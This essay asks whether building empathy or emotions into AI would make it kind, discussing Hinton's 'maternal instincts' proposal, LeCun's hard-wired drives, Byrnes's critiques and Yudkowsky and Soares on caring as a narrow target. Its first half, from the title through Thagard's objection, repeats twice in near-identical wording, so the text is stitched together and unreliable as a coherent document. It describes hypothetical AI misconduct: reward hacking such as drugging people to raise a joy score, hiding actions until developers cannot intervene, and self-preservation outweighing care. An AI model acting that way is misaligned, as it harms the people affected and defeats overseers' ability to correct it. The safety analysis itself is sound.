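# Would giving AI empathy and emotions make it kind?

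## The suggestion and the people who make it

Many AI researchers think that very capable AI systems could seriously harm people or even cause human extinction. People who hear this for the first time often suggest that developers give the AI empathy, compassion or emotions, because a machine that felt for us would be kind to us. The idea appears in online forums, in popular books and, since August 2025, in the speeches of Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for early work on neural networks.

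The suggestion is aimed at the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue what its makers, or humanity, actually want. Nobody yet knows how to ensure this for very capable systems. The hardest case is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. People might be unable to correct such a system or switch it off, so much would depend on its attitude towards them.

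Physics Forums user Posy McPostface gave a typical lay version of the suggestion in *On why the safest form of AI is a simulation*. The poster thought it was futile to try to control or confine an AI. The important thing was for people and the AI to be able to relate to one another, which the poster proposed to achieve by simulating a human brain, including its compassion, empathy and altruism. The poster had never seen anyone argue for this.

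People have since argued for giving AI empathy and emotions. The British writer Eve Poole holds in *Robot Souls* that machines need empathy and compassion, even if these make them less efficient. As Discover reported in *What to Do About a Problem Like AI*, Poole would give them the "junk code" that engineers have so far left out, meaning emotions, free will and a sense of purpose. *Sentience-Based Alignment Strategies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more ambitious and suggests that developers should perhaps aim for a superintelligence with a genuinely compassionate form of consciousness. It argues that attempts to formalize human ethics run into ambiguity, cultural variation and unsettled philosophy. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has proposed empathy as a built-in guardrail.

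The suggestion can mean two things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. The strong claim is that empathy or emotions would guarantee a kind AI, and the modest claim is that they would make one more likely. A single convincing case of an empathic agent behaving cruelly refutes the strong claim but does little to weaken the modest one, just as the death of one person wearing a seat belt does little to weaken the case for seat belts. Testing the modest claim requires comparing AI systems that have empathy or emotions with similar systems that lack them.

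### What the words mean

Picture a con artist who phones a lonely widow every week and means to take her savings.

Cognitive empathy is working out what another being feels or thinks, with or without caring about it. Con artists are very good at this. One who notices that a woman misses her husband uses that to decide what to say to her next.

Affective empathy is having a feeling, or a state that works like one, because another being has it. The con artist feels no fear when the widow is frightened about money.

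Compassion is concern for another's suffering together with the motive to relieve it. *Not just for therapy chatbots*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, makes much the same distinction between compassion and empathy. The motive is the important part, because a person can have affective empathy without it. A softer con artist might feel distressed when the widow cries, but end the call sooner to relieve his own distress and still take her savings.

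An emotion-like state is an internal state of an AI that affects its behaviour as an emotion affects a person's, whether or not the AI feels anything. Suppose the con artist hands his calls over to a chatbot, and one of the chatbot's internal states grows stronger whenever the widow sounds distressed, making it less likely to press her for money. That state affects the chatbot's behaviour as guilt would affect a person's. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* compares this to memory. Human remembering comes with an experience, but people also speak of a laptop's memory, meaning only that it can store and retrieve information.

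People who suggest giving AI empathy nearly always mean compassion. But cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what others think and feel, is probably the easiest kind to get, since it is largely a matter of prediction and a capable system will need it for all sorts of ordinary work. An AI could therefore become as good at reading people as a con artist is, without anyone having tried to make it kind.

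### Four things that must hold

For the suggestion to work, four things have to be true.

1. Developers can build the caring in. Nobody could reform the con artist by explaining to him how the widow feels, because he knows already. Something would have to change what moves him.
2. The caring is for the right beings and the right good. The con artist may adore his own daughter and steal for her sake. Or take a nephew who loves the widow and, to keep her safe from callers, confiscates her phone and her bank card. He cares about the right person and has a poor idea of what is good for her.
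3. The caring leads to kind acts. Someone who feels sorry for the widow may tell her soothing lies about where her money went.
4. The caring lasts as the system grows more capable or changes itself. A con artist who reforms while he is poor and closely watched may relapse once he is rich and nobody is looking. He at least cannot open up his own conscience and edit it, which an advanced AI might be able to do.

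The strong claim is true only if all four conditions always hold. If each had a generous 90 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all four holding would be only about 66 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). These figures are invented, but they show how far four likely conditions can fall short of a guarantee. The modest claim could be true at those odds, or at much worse ones, provided they are better than the odds for an AI built without the caring. It could still be false. Half-successful caring might be worse than none, since the nephew does harm that a stranger would never have bothered to do.

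### How AISafety.info answers

*Why can't we just make a "child AI" and raise it?*, from AISafety.info, a public FAQ on AI risk also known as Stampy, responds to a similar suggestion, which is to start with a childlike AI and bring it up well. It argues that a child learns values using inborn machinery that an AI would not automatically have, and it describes that machinery as fragile and poorly understood. Even in a brain that otherwise works, a few changes in genes or environment can produce a sociopath, who, like the con artist, understands other people's values but has no inner motive to act on them. ("Sociopath" is the popular word; most of the research concerns psychopathy.) The FAQ concludes that if human upbringing sometimes fails on human brains, there is no reason to rely on it for a system with vastly different internals.

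AISafety.info's *Wouldn't a superintelligence be smart enough to avoid misunderstanding our instructions?* argues more forcefully that an AI could understand what people want without caring about it. In one example, an AI ordered to eradicate cancer kills every living thing that might develop it, even though it knows nobody intended this. In another, people know that natural selection produced the sex drive because sex led to offspring, but they use contraception because they have the drive without sharing its "purpose". A superintelligence could likewise know what its makers intended and pursue something else. The article acknowledges in a footnote that researchers dispute how far the comparison with evolution applies to AI.

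Today's language models usually understand what a user means and act on it, so the cancer example, in which a badly worded order causes mass death, no longer looks like the most likely way for things to go wrong. The contraception example is more relevant now, because the creature in it understands everything and carries on regardless.

AISafety.info's *What can we expect the motivations of a superintelligent machine to be?* argues that caring does not simply come with intelligence, since not every possible mind has concern for humans, and that developers do not yet know how to implant it. It allows one possible exception, which some people have argued for, in machines derived from emulating a whole human brain. This argument therefore applies least to the Physics Forums poster's version of the idea, though the emulated brain could just as well be the con artist's.

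Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar view on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligence would kill everyone. Their page *Will AIs have human-like emotions?* answers "Probably not", because an AI need not resemble people to be good at solving problems, even when the problem is to imitate people. Another page, *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, explains how this could be so with the example of curiosity, the feeling that leads people to investigate odd things. A different kind of mind could notice that odd things sometimes prove useful later and investigate them when it calculates that doing so is worth the effort, without feeling anything. If that is right, doing a task well is weak evidence of the emotion that drives people to do it, and a chatbot's kind words are weak evidence of compassion.

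All of this suggests that intelligence or a good upbringing won't automatically make an AI caring. It leaves open whether developers could learn to build caring in deliberately, and whether that would make a good outcome more likely. AISafety.info's *Aren't there easy solutions to AI alignment?* lists telling the AI to be friendly among the intuitive proposals that most people in the field consider flawed, incomplete or hard to carry out. It also warns that many safety measures work only while an AI is relatively weak.

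### Hinton's maternal instincts

Hinton presented the best-known version of the suggestion on 12 August 2025, in a keynote at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. As Shibu reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With ‘Maternal Instincts’* (2025), Hinton expects AI to become "much" more intelligent than people, and wants developers to create systems with maternal instincts that care deeply about people.

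Companies hope to keep AI permanently subservient, but Geoffrey Hinton thinks this will not work, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. He expects the machines to be too clever and to have reasons to resist. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes his warning about an AI goal to "get more control". Hinton argues that less intelligent beings hardly ever control much more intelligent ones. The one exception he knows of is a baby, who controls its mother because she cares about it. He therefore suggests that people stop trying to be AI's boss and try to become its baby. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, quotes his summary of the alternatives: "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me."

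He did not offer a method. According to CNN, he said in the speech that it was not clear to him how to do this technically, but that researchers must work on it. His proposal is a goal for research, and it assumes that developers can build the caring in.

The mother and baby show that a large gap in ability need not end badly for the weaker side, but they are less helpful as a model for engineers. Evolution shaped both over millions of years, so that a baby's cry affects its mother's brain, and nothing comparable has fitted people and AI systems to each other. Harrison Dupré questions whether a maternal instinct exists at all. This damages Hinton's argument less than it might seem, because he only needs mothers to care reliably, whether from instinct, learning, social expectation or some mixture. But to the extent that the care comes from social expectation, which Hinton himself mentioned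 at Ai4, it will be hard to reproduce in a system more powerful than the society around it.

Hinton said at Ai4 that a caring AI was the only good outcome. That makes caring necessary for human safety, but he does not quite claim that it would be enough.

He has repeated the proposal since, with some shifts of emphasis. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reported that he made it again at the Sana AI Summit in New York in late May 2026, and that cognitive scientists disputed it, partly over whether AI is a new kind of entity or a tool for prediction. About a week later, 听雨's *Hinton吹哨了* (2026) excerpted an interview in which his interest had moved from how to restrain a superintelligence to why it would be willing to treat people well. Ma's *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026) quotes him as saying in September that the main concern of present systems "is not our well-being"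 but whatever goal people give them, and that in pursuing it they may arrive at subgoals that involve getting rid of people. In October, Sina's *图灵奖和诺奖双料得主辛顿绝望改口* (2026) described a bleaker interview clip, in which he said that humanity is finished once a superintelligence's concern for itself outweighs its protection of people.

### Would a caring AI stay caring?

At Ai4, Hinton gave a reason for optimism about this. According to CNN, he said most of these AI mothers would not want to get rid of their maternal instinct, because they would not want people to die. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. A mother offered a pill that would end her love for her child would refuse it, because she loves the child now and can foresee that the pill would lead her to neglect the child. According to AISafety.info, most superintelligent systems would similarly try to preserve their original goals,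 whatever those goals were.

Fourteen months later, he sounded less sure. On 20 October 2026, at the Starmus festival in Tenerife, he urged developers to build in lasting concern for people. But he questioned whether that concern could last in systems that surpass human abilities and can change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, which drew on the Spanish news agency EFE.

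The two positions are compatible, because the pill argument covers less than it appears to. It applies only to a system that already cares about people more than anything else and can foresee what a change to itself will do. It doesn't rule out a rewrite that weakens the caring by accident. It also doesn't cover a system in which caring is one drive among several, as it is in people, who often find ways around their own drives, as they do with contraception. In such a system, self-preservation might outweigh caring when the system decides what to rewrite. Hinton also applied the argument only to "most" of the AI mothers, and if these systems are as powerful as he expects, even one exception could be dangerous.

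### Thagard's objection

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Paul Thagard thinks the proposal fails much earlier, because the caring can't be built in. TechCentral.ie reports his objection that maternal instincts in people depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers do not have. One example is the hormone oxytocin, which helps mammals bond with their young. If caring consists partly of such biological processes, software cannot have it.

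Other critics agree with the conclusion but want a better reason for it. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* includes a passage by writers who think AI can mechanise some kinds of intelligence but not emotional intelligence, and who say biochemistry cannot be the whole explanation. They also object that simulated emotion is strategic. This seems to me the more worrying point, or at least the one closer to the con artist, whose sympathy on the telephone is strategic throughout.

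## The suggestion and the people who make it

Many AI researchers think that very capable AI systems could seriously harm people or even cause human extinction. People who hear this for the first time often answer that developers should give the AI empathy, compassion or emotions, because a machine that felt for people would be kind to them. The idea appears in online forums, popular books and, since August 2025, the speeches of Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for early work on neural networks.

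The suggestion is meant to address the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue what its makers, or humanity, actually want. Nobody yet knows how to ensure this for very capable systems. The hardest case is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. People might be unable to correct such a system or switch it off, so their welfare would depend heavily on its disposition towards them.

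Posy McPostface, a Physics Forums user, gave a typical lay version of the suggestion in *On why the safest form of AI is a simulation*. The post proposed simulating a human brain, including its compassion, empathy and altruism, so that people and the AI could relate to one another. McPostface thought this ability to relate was what mattered, and that trying to control or confine an AI was futile. The poster had never seen anyone argue for simulating a brain for this reason.

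The British writer Eve Poole argues in *Robot Souls* that machines need empathy and compassion, even if this makes them somewhat less efficient. As Discover reported in *What to Do About a Problem Like AI*, she would give them the "junk code" that people have so far left out, meaning emotions, free will and a sense of purpose. *Sentience-Based Alignment Strategies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more ambitious proposal, that developers should perhaps aim for a superintelligence with a genuinely compassionate form of consciousness. Its reason is that attempts to write human ethics down formally run into ambiguity, cultural variation and unsettled philosophy. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has proposed empathy as a built-in guardrail.

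The suggestion can be a strong claim, that empathy or emotions would guarantee a kind AI, or a modest one, that they would make a kind AI more likely. People who argue about it often have different claims in mind. A single convincing case of an empathic agent behaving cruelly refutes the strong claim but barely weakens the modest one, just as one death in a car crash barely weakens the case for seat belts. Testing the modest claim takes more work, because it requires comparing AI systems that have empathy or emotions with similar systems that don't.

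### What the words mean

Picture a con artist who phones a lonely widow every week and means to take her savings.

Cognitive empathy is working out what another being feels or thinks, with or without caring about it. Con artists are very good at this. When a con artist hears that a woman misses her husband, he uses that to decide what to say to her next.

Affective empathy is having a feeling, or a state that works like one, because another being has it. The con artist feels no fear when the widow is frightened about money.

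Compassion is concern for another's suffering and the motive to relieve it. *Not just for therapy chatbots*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, makes much the same distinction between compassion and empathy. The motive is the important part, because someone can feel affective empathy without helping. A softer con artist might get a knot in his stomach when the widow cries, but deal with it by ending the call sooner, and she would still lose her savings.

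An emotion-like state is an internal state of an AI that affects its behaviour as an emotion affects a person's, whether or not the AI feels anything. Suppose the con artist hands his calls over to a chatbot. If some internal state of the chatbot rises whenever the widow sounds distressed, and makes it less likely to press her for money, that state functions as guilt does in a person. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* compares this to memory. Human remembering comes with an experience, yet people talk about a laptop's memory, meaning only that it can store and retrieve information.

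When people say "give it empathy", they nearly always mean compassion. But cognitive empathy is probably the easiest kind for an AI to get, since it is largely a matter of prediction, and a capable system will need it for many ordinary tasks. An AI could therefore read people as well as a con artist does without anyone having tried to make it kind.

### Four things that must hold

For the suggestion to work, four things have to be true.

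1. Developers can build the caring in. Nobody could reform the con artist by explaining to him how the widow feels, because he knows already. Something would have to change what moves him.
2. The caring is for the right beings and the right good. The con artist may adore his own daughter and steal for her sake. Or take a nephew who loves the widow and, to keep her safe from callers, confiscates her phone and her bank card. He cares about the right person and has a poor idea of what is good for her.
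3. The caring leads to kind acts. Someone who feels sorry for the widow may tell her soothing lies about where her money went.
4. The caring lasts as the system grows more capable or changes itself. A con artist who reforms while he is poor and under watch may relapse once he is rich and nobody is looking. He at least cannot open up his own conscience and edit it, which an advanced AI might be able to do.

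The strong claim needs all four of these to hold without fail. If each had a 90 per cent chance, a generous figure chosen only for illustration, and the four were independent, the chance of all of them holding would be about 66 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The modest claim can be true at those odds, or at much worse ones, provided they are better than the odds for an AI without the caring. It could still be false, because half-successful caring might turn out worse than none, as with the nephew, who does harm that a stranger would never have bothered to do.

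### How AISafety.info answers

*Why can't we just make a "child AI" and raise it?*, an entry in AISafety.info's public FAQ on AI risk (also known as Stampy), addresses the similar suggestion that we start with a childlike AI and bring it up well. It replies that a child learns values using inborn machinery that an AI would not automatically have, and it describes that machinery as fragile and poorly understood. Even in a brain that otherwise works, a few changes in genes or environment can produce a sociopath who, like the con artist, understands other people's values but has no inner motive to act on them. ("Sociopath" is the popular word; most research concerns psychopathy.) Since human upbringing sometimes fails even on human brains, nobody should rely on it for a system with vastly different internals.

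AISafety.info's *Wouldn't a superintelligence be smart enough to avoid misunderstanding our instructions?* argues more forcefully that an AI can understand what people want without caring about it. In one example, an AI ordered to eradicate cancer kills every living thing that might develop it, knowing that nobody intended this. In another, people know that natural selection produced the sex drive because sex led to offspring, but they use contraception anyway because they have the drive and do not share the "purpose". A superintelligence could likewise know what its makers intended and pursue something else. A footnote concedes that some researchers dispute how relevant the comparison with evolution is.

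The cancer example is less convincing than it was, because today's language models usually grasp what a user means and act on it. Mass death from a badly worded order no longer looks like the most likely way for things to go wrong. The contraception example is still convincing, because the creature in it understands everything and carries on anyway.

AISafety.info's *What can we expect the motivations of a superintelligent machine to be?* argues that an intelligent machine would not automatically care about humans, because not every possible mind does and developers do not yet know how to implant that concern. It allows one possible exception, which some people have argued for, in machines derived from emulating a whole human brain. The argument therefore applies least to the version of the idea that the Physics Forums poster chose, though the emulated brain might just as well be the con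 artist's.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar line on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that building superintelligence would kill everyone. In *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, they answer "Probably not", because an AI need not resemble people to be good at solving problems, even when the problem is to imitate people. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, they illustrate this with curiosity. People investigate odd things because they feel curious. Another kind of mind could notice that odd things sometimes prove useful later, work out when investigating them is worth the effort, and do so without feeling anything. If that is right, doing a task well is weak evidence of having the emotion that drives people to do it, so a chatbot's kind words are weak evidence of compassion.

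All of this counts against the hope that an AI will come to care simply because it is clever or has had a good upbringing. It leaves open whether developers could learn to build in caring deliberately, and whether doing so would improve the odds. AISafety.info's *Aren't there easy solutions to AI alignment?* offers little encouragement there either. It lists telling the AI to be friendly among the intuitive proposals that people generally consider flawed, incomplete or hard to carry out, and warns that many safety measures work only while an AI is relatively weak.

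### Hinton's maternal instincts

Hinton presented the best-known version of the suggestion on 12 August 2025, in a keynote at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. As Shibu reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With ‘Maternal Instincts’* (2025), he expects AI to become "much" more intelligent than humans, so he wants developers to create systems with maternal instincts that care deeply about people.

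The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports Hinton's view that some developers' hope of keeping AI permanently subservient will fail. He thinks the machines will be too clever and will have reasons to resist. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes him warning of an AI goal to "get more control". Less intelligent beings hardly ever control much more intelligent ones, and the one exception Hinton knows of is a baby, who controls its mother because she cares about it. He therefore argues that people should try to be AI's baby rather than its boss. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, quotes his summary of the alternatives: "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me."

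He proposed a goal for research but no method for reaching it. According to CNN's account of the speech, he said it was not clear to him how anyone could do this technically, but that researchers must work on it. His proposal assumes that developers will find some way to build the caring in.

Mothers and babies do show that a large gap in ability need not end badly for the weaker side, but they are less helpful as a model for engineers. Evolution shaped both over millions of years, so that a baby's cry affects its mother's brain, and nothing comparable has fitted people and AI systems to each other. Harrison Dupré questions whether a maternal instinct exists at all. Hinton's argument doesn't depend on one, since it requires only that mothers care reliably, whether through instinct, learning, social pressure or some mixture. But to the extent that their care comes from social pressure, which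 Hinton himself mentioned at Ai4, it will be hard to reproduce in a system more powerful than the society around it.

Hinton called a caring AI the only good outcome. That makes caring necessary for human safety, but leaves open whether it would be enough.

He has since repeated the proposal, with some shifts of emphasis. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reported that he made it again around the time of the Sana AI Summit in New York in late May 2026, and that cognitive scientists disputed it, partly over whether AI is a new kind of entity or a tool for prediction. In June, *Hinton吹哨了* (听雨, 2026) excerpted an interview in which his interest had moved from how to restrain a superintelligence to why it would be willing to treat people well. In September he described how far present systems are from that. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that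 their main concern "is not our well-being". He said they pursue whatever goal people give them, and on the way may arrive at subgoals that involve getting rid of people. In an interview clip featured in Sina's *图灵奖和诺奖双料得主辛顿绝望改口* (2026), from October, he is bleaker, saying that humanity is finished once a superintelligence's concern for itself outweighs its protection of people.

### Would a caring AI stay caring?

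At Ai4, Hinton gave a reason for optimism about this. According to CNN, he said that most of these AI mothers would not want to get rid of their maternal instinct, because they would not want people to die. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. A mother offered a pill that would end her love for her child would refuse it, because she loves the child now and can foresee that she would neglect the child after taking it. AISafety.info similarly predicts that most superintelligent systems would try to preserve their original goals, whatever those goals were.

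Fourteen months later, Hinton sounded less sure. At the Starmus festival in Tenerife on 20 October 2026, he urged developers to build lasting concern for people into AI, but questioned whether that concern could endure in systems that can surpass human abilities and change their own code (EconoTimes, *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, drawing on the Spanish news agency EFE).

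The two positions are compatible, because the pill argument applies only to a system that already cares about people more than about anything else and can foresee what a change to itself will do. It doesn't rule out a rewrite that weakens the caring by accident. It also doesn't cover a system in which caring is one drive among several, as it is in people, who often find ways around their own drives, as they do with contraception. In such a system, self-preservation might outweigh caring when the system decides what to rewrite. Hinton also spoke only of most of the AI mothers, and if these systems are as powerful as he expects, even one exception could be too many.

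### Thagard's objection

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Paul Thagard thinks caring can't be built into AI in the first place. According to TechCentral.ie, he argues that maternal instincts in people depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. One example is the hormone oxytocin, which helps mammals bond with their young. If caring partly consists of such things, software cannot have it.

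Other critics agree with the conclusion but want a better reason for it. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* includes a passage by writers who think AI can mechanise some kinds of intelligence but not emotional intelligence, and that biochemistry cannot fully explain why. They also object that simulated emotion is strategic. This objection is more troubling for anyone worried about safety, because the con artist's sympathy on the telephone is entirely strategic.

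Hinton would reject the premise. In the June interview he said that AI systems are already conscious, and that he seldom mentions it because it puts people off the rest of his message about safety. But a defender of the proposal does not have to agree that AI systems are conscious. The widow's savings are safe if the caller never takes them, whatever he feels. Similarly, an emotion-like state that reliably stopped an AI from harming people would protect them even if the AI experienced nothing.

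The argument then depends on the word "reliably". TechCentral.ie's writer adds to Thagard's point by saying that simulated caring doesn't guarantee how an AI will behave once incentives change. That is a fair objection to the strong claim, though parents with all the right hormones sometimes neglect their children too. Biology may still matter in practice. A mother cannot easily switch off her attachment when it becomes inconvenient, because so much of it is outside her control, and the developers of a caring AI would need to find a software equivalent.

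## Why building in care restates the alignment problem

"Make it care about people" describes the AI everyone would like to have, but engineers would still have to work out what code to write or what to train the system on, which is the alignment problem again. Hinton left that question open, while Yann LeCun has at least sketched an answer.

### LeCun's hard-wired drives

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to Hinton's speech by calling the idea a simplified version of something he had proposed for years. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control* quotes his plan to "hardwire the architecture of AI systems" so that they can pursue only the objectives people give them, within guardrails. The Decoder reported that these guardrails include empathy and subservience to humans. They also include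 many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compares the guardrails to animal instincts.

LeCun's 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes building empathy into an AI's "intrinsic cost" module, which takes in the state of the world and produces a single number, the AI's discomfort. The AI picks actions that it predicts will keep this number low over the long run. A low battery or dangerous heat would raise the number. Exploring somewhere new would lower it, and so would "perceiving joy in nearby humans", which is how he hopes to get empathy. Neither learning nor outside interference could alter the module. This would partly address the worry that a caring AI might stop caring, but it would also preserve any mistakes in the module.

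In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes, who researches how to align brain-like AI, collects everything LeCun's paper says about the module. He finds a few sentence fragments about kindness, but somebody would need to write code. He agrees that such code must be possible in principle, because some mechanism in most people's brains makes them care. But nobody knows how that mechanism works.

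Byrnes guesses at what LeCun might have in mind. Developers would film a robot flailing about and pay people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether nearby humans are experiencing joy, whether anyone is praising the robot, and whether anyone is in pain. A neural network would learn to predict the ratings, and the developers would then freeze it and put it in the module. Byrnes then imagines a robot that straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips until they are so delirious that they thank it for leaving the drips on. The network might give this scene the highest ratings.

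The robot wouldn't necessarily do this. Byrnes points out that heroin would feel wonderful to him, but he isn't trying to get any. Still, he sees no strong reason to expect the robot to refrain. He worries because the network learned from ordinary footage, so its ratings of very unusual scenes could be badly wrong, and a planning AI will actively search for scenes that the network overrates. In one of his examples, an AI that enjoys films of happy people starts making its own and discovers that certain odd textures produce extremely high ratings.

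LeCun could fairly reply that his paper is a vision of a research programme, and that every part of it is sketchy. Byrnes answers that this part is different, because if someone proposed to engineer a new intelligent species and wrote only a few vague sentences about whether it would care about humans, people would want the work stopped until there was a better answer.

### A joy detector

An invented example shows why the gap is hard to fill. Suppose a system's reward is the total joy a detector reads in the people around it. Plan A truly helps ten people, but they still get tired and cross, so the detector reads 0.7 for each, a total of 7. Plan B drugs them until they smile, and the detector reads 1.0 for each, a total of 10. The system may be able to predict that nobody wants to be drugged, but it picks B because its reward depends only on the detector's readings and not on what people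 want.

The obvious fix is a penalty of, say, 0.5 for each person drugged. That works against drugging, but it doesn't cover a plan C in which the system flatters the ten people all day and keeps them away from anyone who might disagree.

| Plan | Reading per person | Total | Total with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: help them | 0.7 | 7 | 7 |
| B: drug them | 1.0 | 10 | 5 |
| C: flatter and isolate them | 0.9 | 9 | 9 |

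The developers can penalise isolation as well, but the system may then find a plan D that is harmful in some other way. It chooses the highest-scoring plan it generates, and generating more plans can raise the top score but never lower it. A system that generates more plans is therefore more likely to find a harmful one that its developers failed to penalise.

A better detector doesn't help much. Even if it read joy directly from the brain, plan B might still win, because the drugged people might really be blissful. The developers could reward consent instead, but Byrnes's patients consent enthusiastically. They could ask people beforehand, but then they have to decide how much to tell them, and what to do about babies or people who would happily agree to something that will ruin them. By then the developers are writing a theory of what is good for people, which building in care was supposed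 to make unnecessary.

Developers might try to correct the system whenever it goes wrong. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of training AI by reward, have proposed something like this. Their reward would combine measurements such as a user's sleep and step count, and would adjust based on how satisfied the user said they were. Byrnes replies in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that an AI could raise the step count by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker. He accepts that developers can fix such problems today by switching the system off and editing the reward. The method fails once a system can plan well enough to treat its developers' corrections as an obstacle and hide what it is doing until they can no longer intervene.

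No version of empathy that anyone has specified guarantees kindness. A defender of empathy will object that the joy detector isn't empathy, and that a system with real empathy would never choose plan B. But real empathy rules out plan B only if it is defined as whatever produces kind acts, and that definition gives developers no method for building it.

The modest claim, that building in care would improve the odds of a good outcome, is easier to defend. Rewarding an AI when it detects joy in people's faces might well be worse than building in no care at all, since an AI with no interest in faces has no reason to drug people to make them smile. But that problem comes from a crude reward pursued without limit. A better kind of care, in a system that pursues it less relentlessly, might still improve the odds.

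### How narrow is the target?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that slightly better caring would help. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target and that a near miss could be catastrophic. An AI that cared a little about people getting what they want might grant every wish within some budget, so humanity would end the first time somebody wished for it. It might govern by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, even if people outgrew them. Or it might count nearly all life forms equally as "people" and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer these as illustrations and expect the reality to be stranger.

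They also argue that an agent acts on more than one preference at a time. Humans who want to preserve nature would still eliminate the mosquitoes that kill children if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to change them to satisfy its other preferences.

Other researchers think that even slight kindness in an AI could save people's lives. A superintelligence might control so much matter and energy that a billionth of it would keep everyone comfortable. Humans already spend more than a millionth of their resources on creatures too weak to demand anything, even though they did not evolve to do this. AI systems learn from human writing, and their developers reward them for treating people well, so it would be odd to be confident that no trace of kindness could survive. Yudkowsky and Soares think this hope is probably mistaken, because even a trace of kindness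 would have to be exactly the right kind.

The examples show that there are many ways to care badly, which is a serious problem for the strong claim, but they don't show how likely each one is. Training doesn't pick a form of caring at random, and a system that has read many people's complaints about meddling relatives has at least some material for learning a better form. The modest claim is easier to defend because some of the bad outcomes would still be better than extinction. Most people would prefer a world stuck with the morals of the 2020s to one with no people, though perhaps not a world that fulfilled everyone's spite and cruelty, which is another of the examples.

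Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that developers might not need to write out everything that is good for people, which weakens the lesson of the joy detector. In principle, developers could build an AI that works out what people are trying to do and is motivated to help, which Yudkowsky and Soares call "do what we mean". They think humanity could one day solve this, but that it is unrealistic with present methods, because developers grow today's systems by training and can't inspect or shape their motives precisely.

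### Would empathy arise by itself?

Even if developers can't specify empathy, it might emerge on its own. Yudkowsky and Soares think it won't, and on the site for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they extend their argument about curiosity to friendship and honour. Beren Millidge disagrees about empathy in particular, arguing in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that it comes from the way brains learn what is good and bad.

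A brain gets only a few direct rewards and punishments, such as food and pain, and has to guess the value of everything else. It does this with a learned reward model, which predicts how rewarding a situation will be from the brain's internal code for that situation. An efficient brain won't store separate concepts of pain for itself and for others, so its code for "I am in pain" will be close to its code for "my friend is in pain". If the reward model gives similar values to similar codes, the friend's pain will feel bad too. This is a simple form of empathy, and in a sense it is a mistake in the brain's prediction.

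The theory predicts more empathy for beings that resemble oneself, and Millidge cites evidence that people do feel more for their own group and for closely related species. He also notes that rats will refuse to pull a lever for food if doing so gives another rat a painful shock. An AI with a learned reward model might develop some empathy for humans if its codes for human experiences were similar enough to the codes for its own. Human text could make these codes more similar, although living in a data centre might keep them different. Even Millidge calls empathy "not a silver bullet", since humans have spent much of their history at war despite being empathic.

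Byrnes thinks this is obviously wrong, and *Against empathy-by-default* explains why using tofu and feta. The two look alike, so a child who loves tofu might expect to love feta, but only until the first bite. Watching your friend Ahmed eat tofu likewise resembles eating it yourself, but you taste nothing and stay hungry. A competent learning system learns the difference and stops treating Ahmed's meals as rewarding. Byrnes expects this accidental kind of empathy to vanish within minutes, probably in infancy. If it lasts in humans, some evolved mechanism must be protecting it.

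The rat evidence is inconclusive, because rats may have such a mechanism too. One commenter suggested that no correction would come for young animals in a very social species, because they depend on others and so the welfare of others really does predict their own. Byrnes replied that people drop the habits of childhood once their circumstances change. For example, he didn't drive as a child, when it was illegal and dangerous, but he started without a second thought when he was old enough.

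Byrnes has the stronger argument, at least for an agent that keeps learning throughout its life. A system whose learning stopped early might keep its mistakes, and Millidge suggests that developers could encourage useful mistakes by choosing the training data or editing the internal codes. But then they would be building in empathy deliberately, so they would have to decide whose feelings should count and how much.

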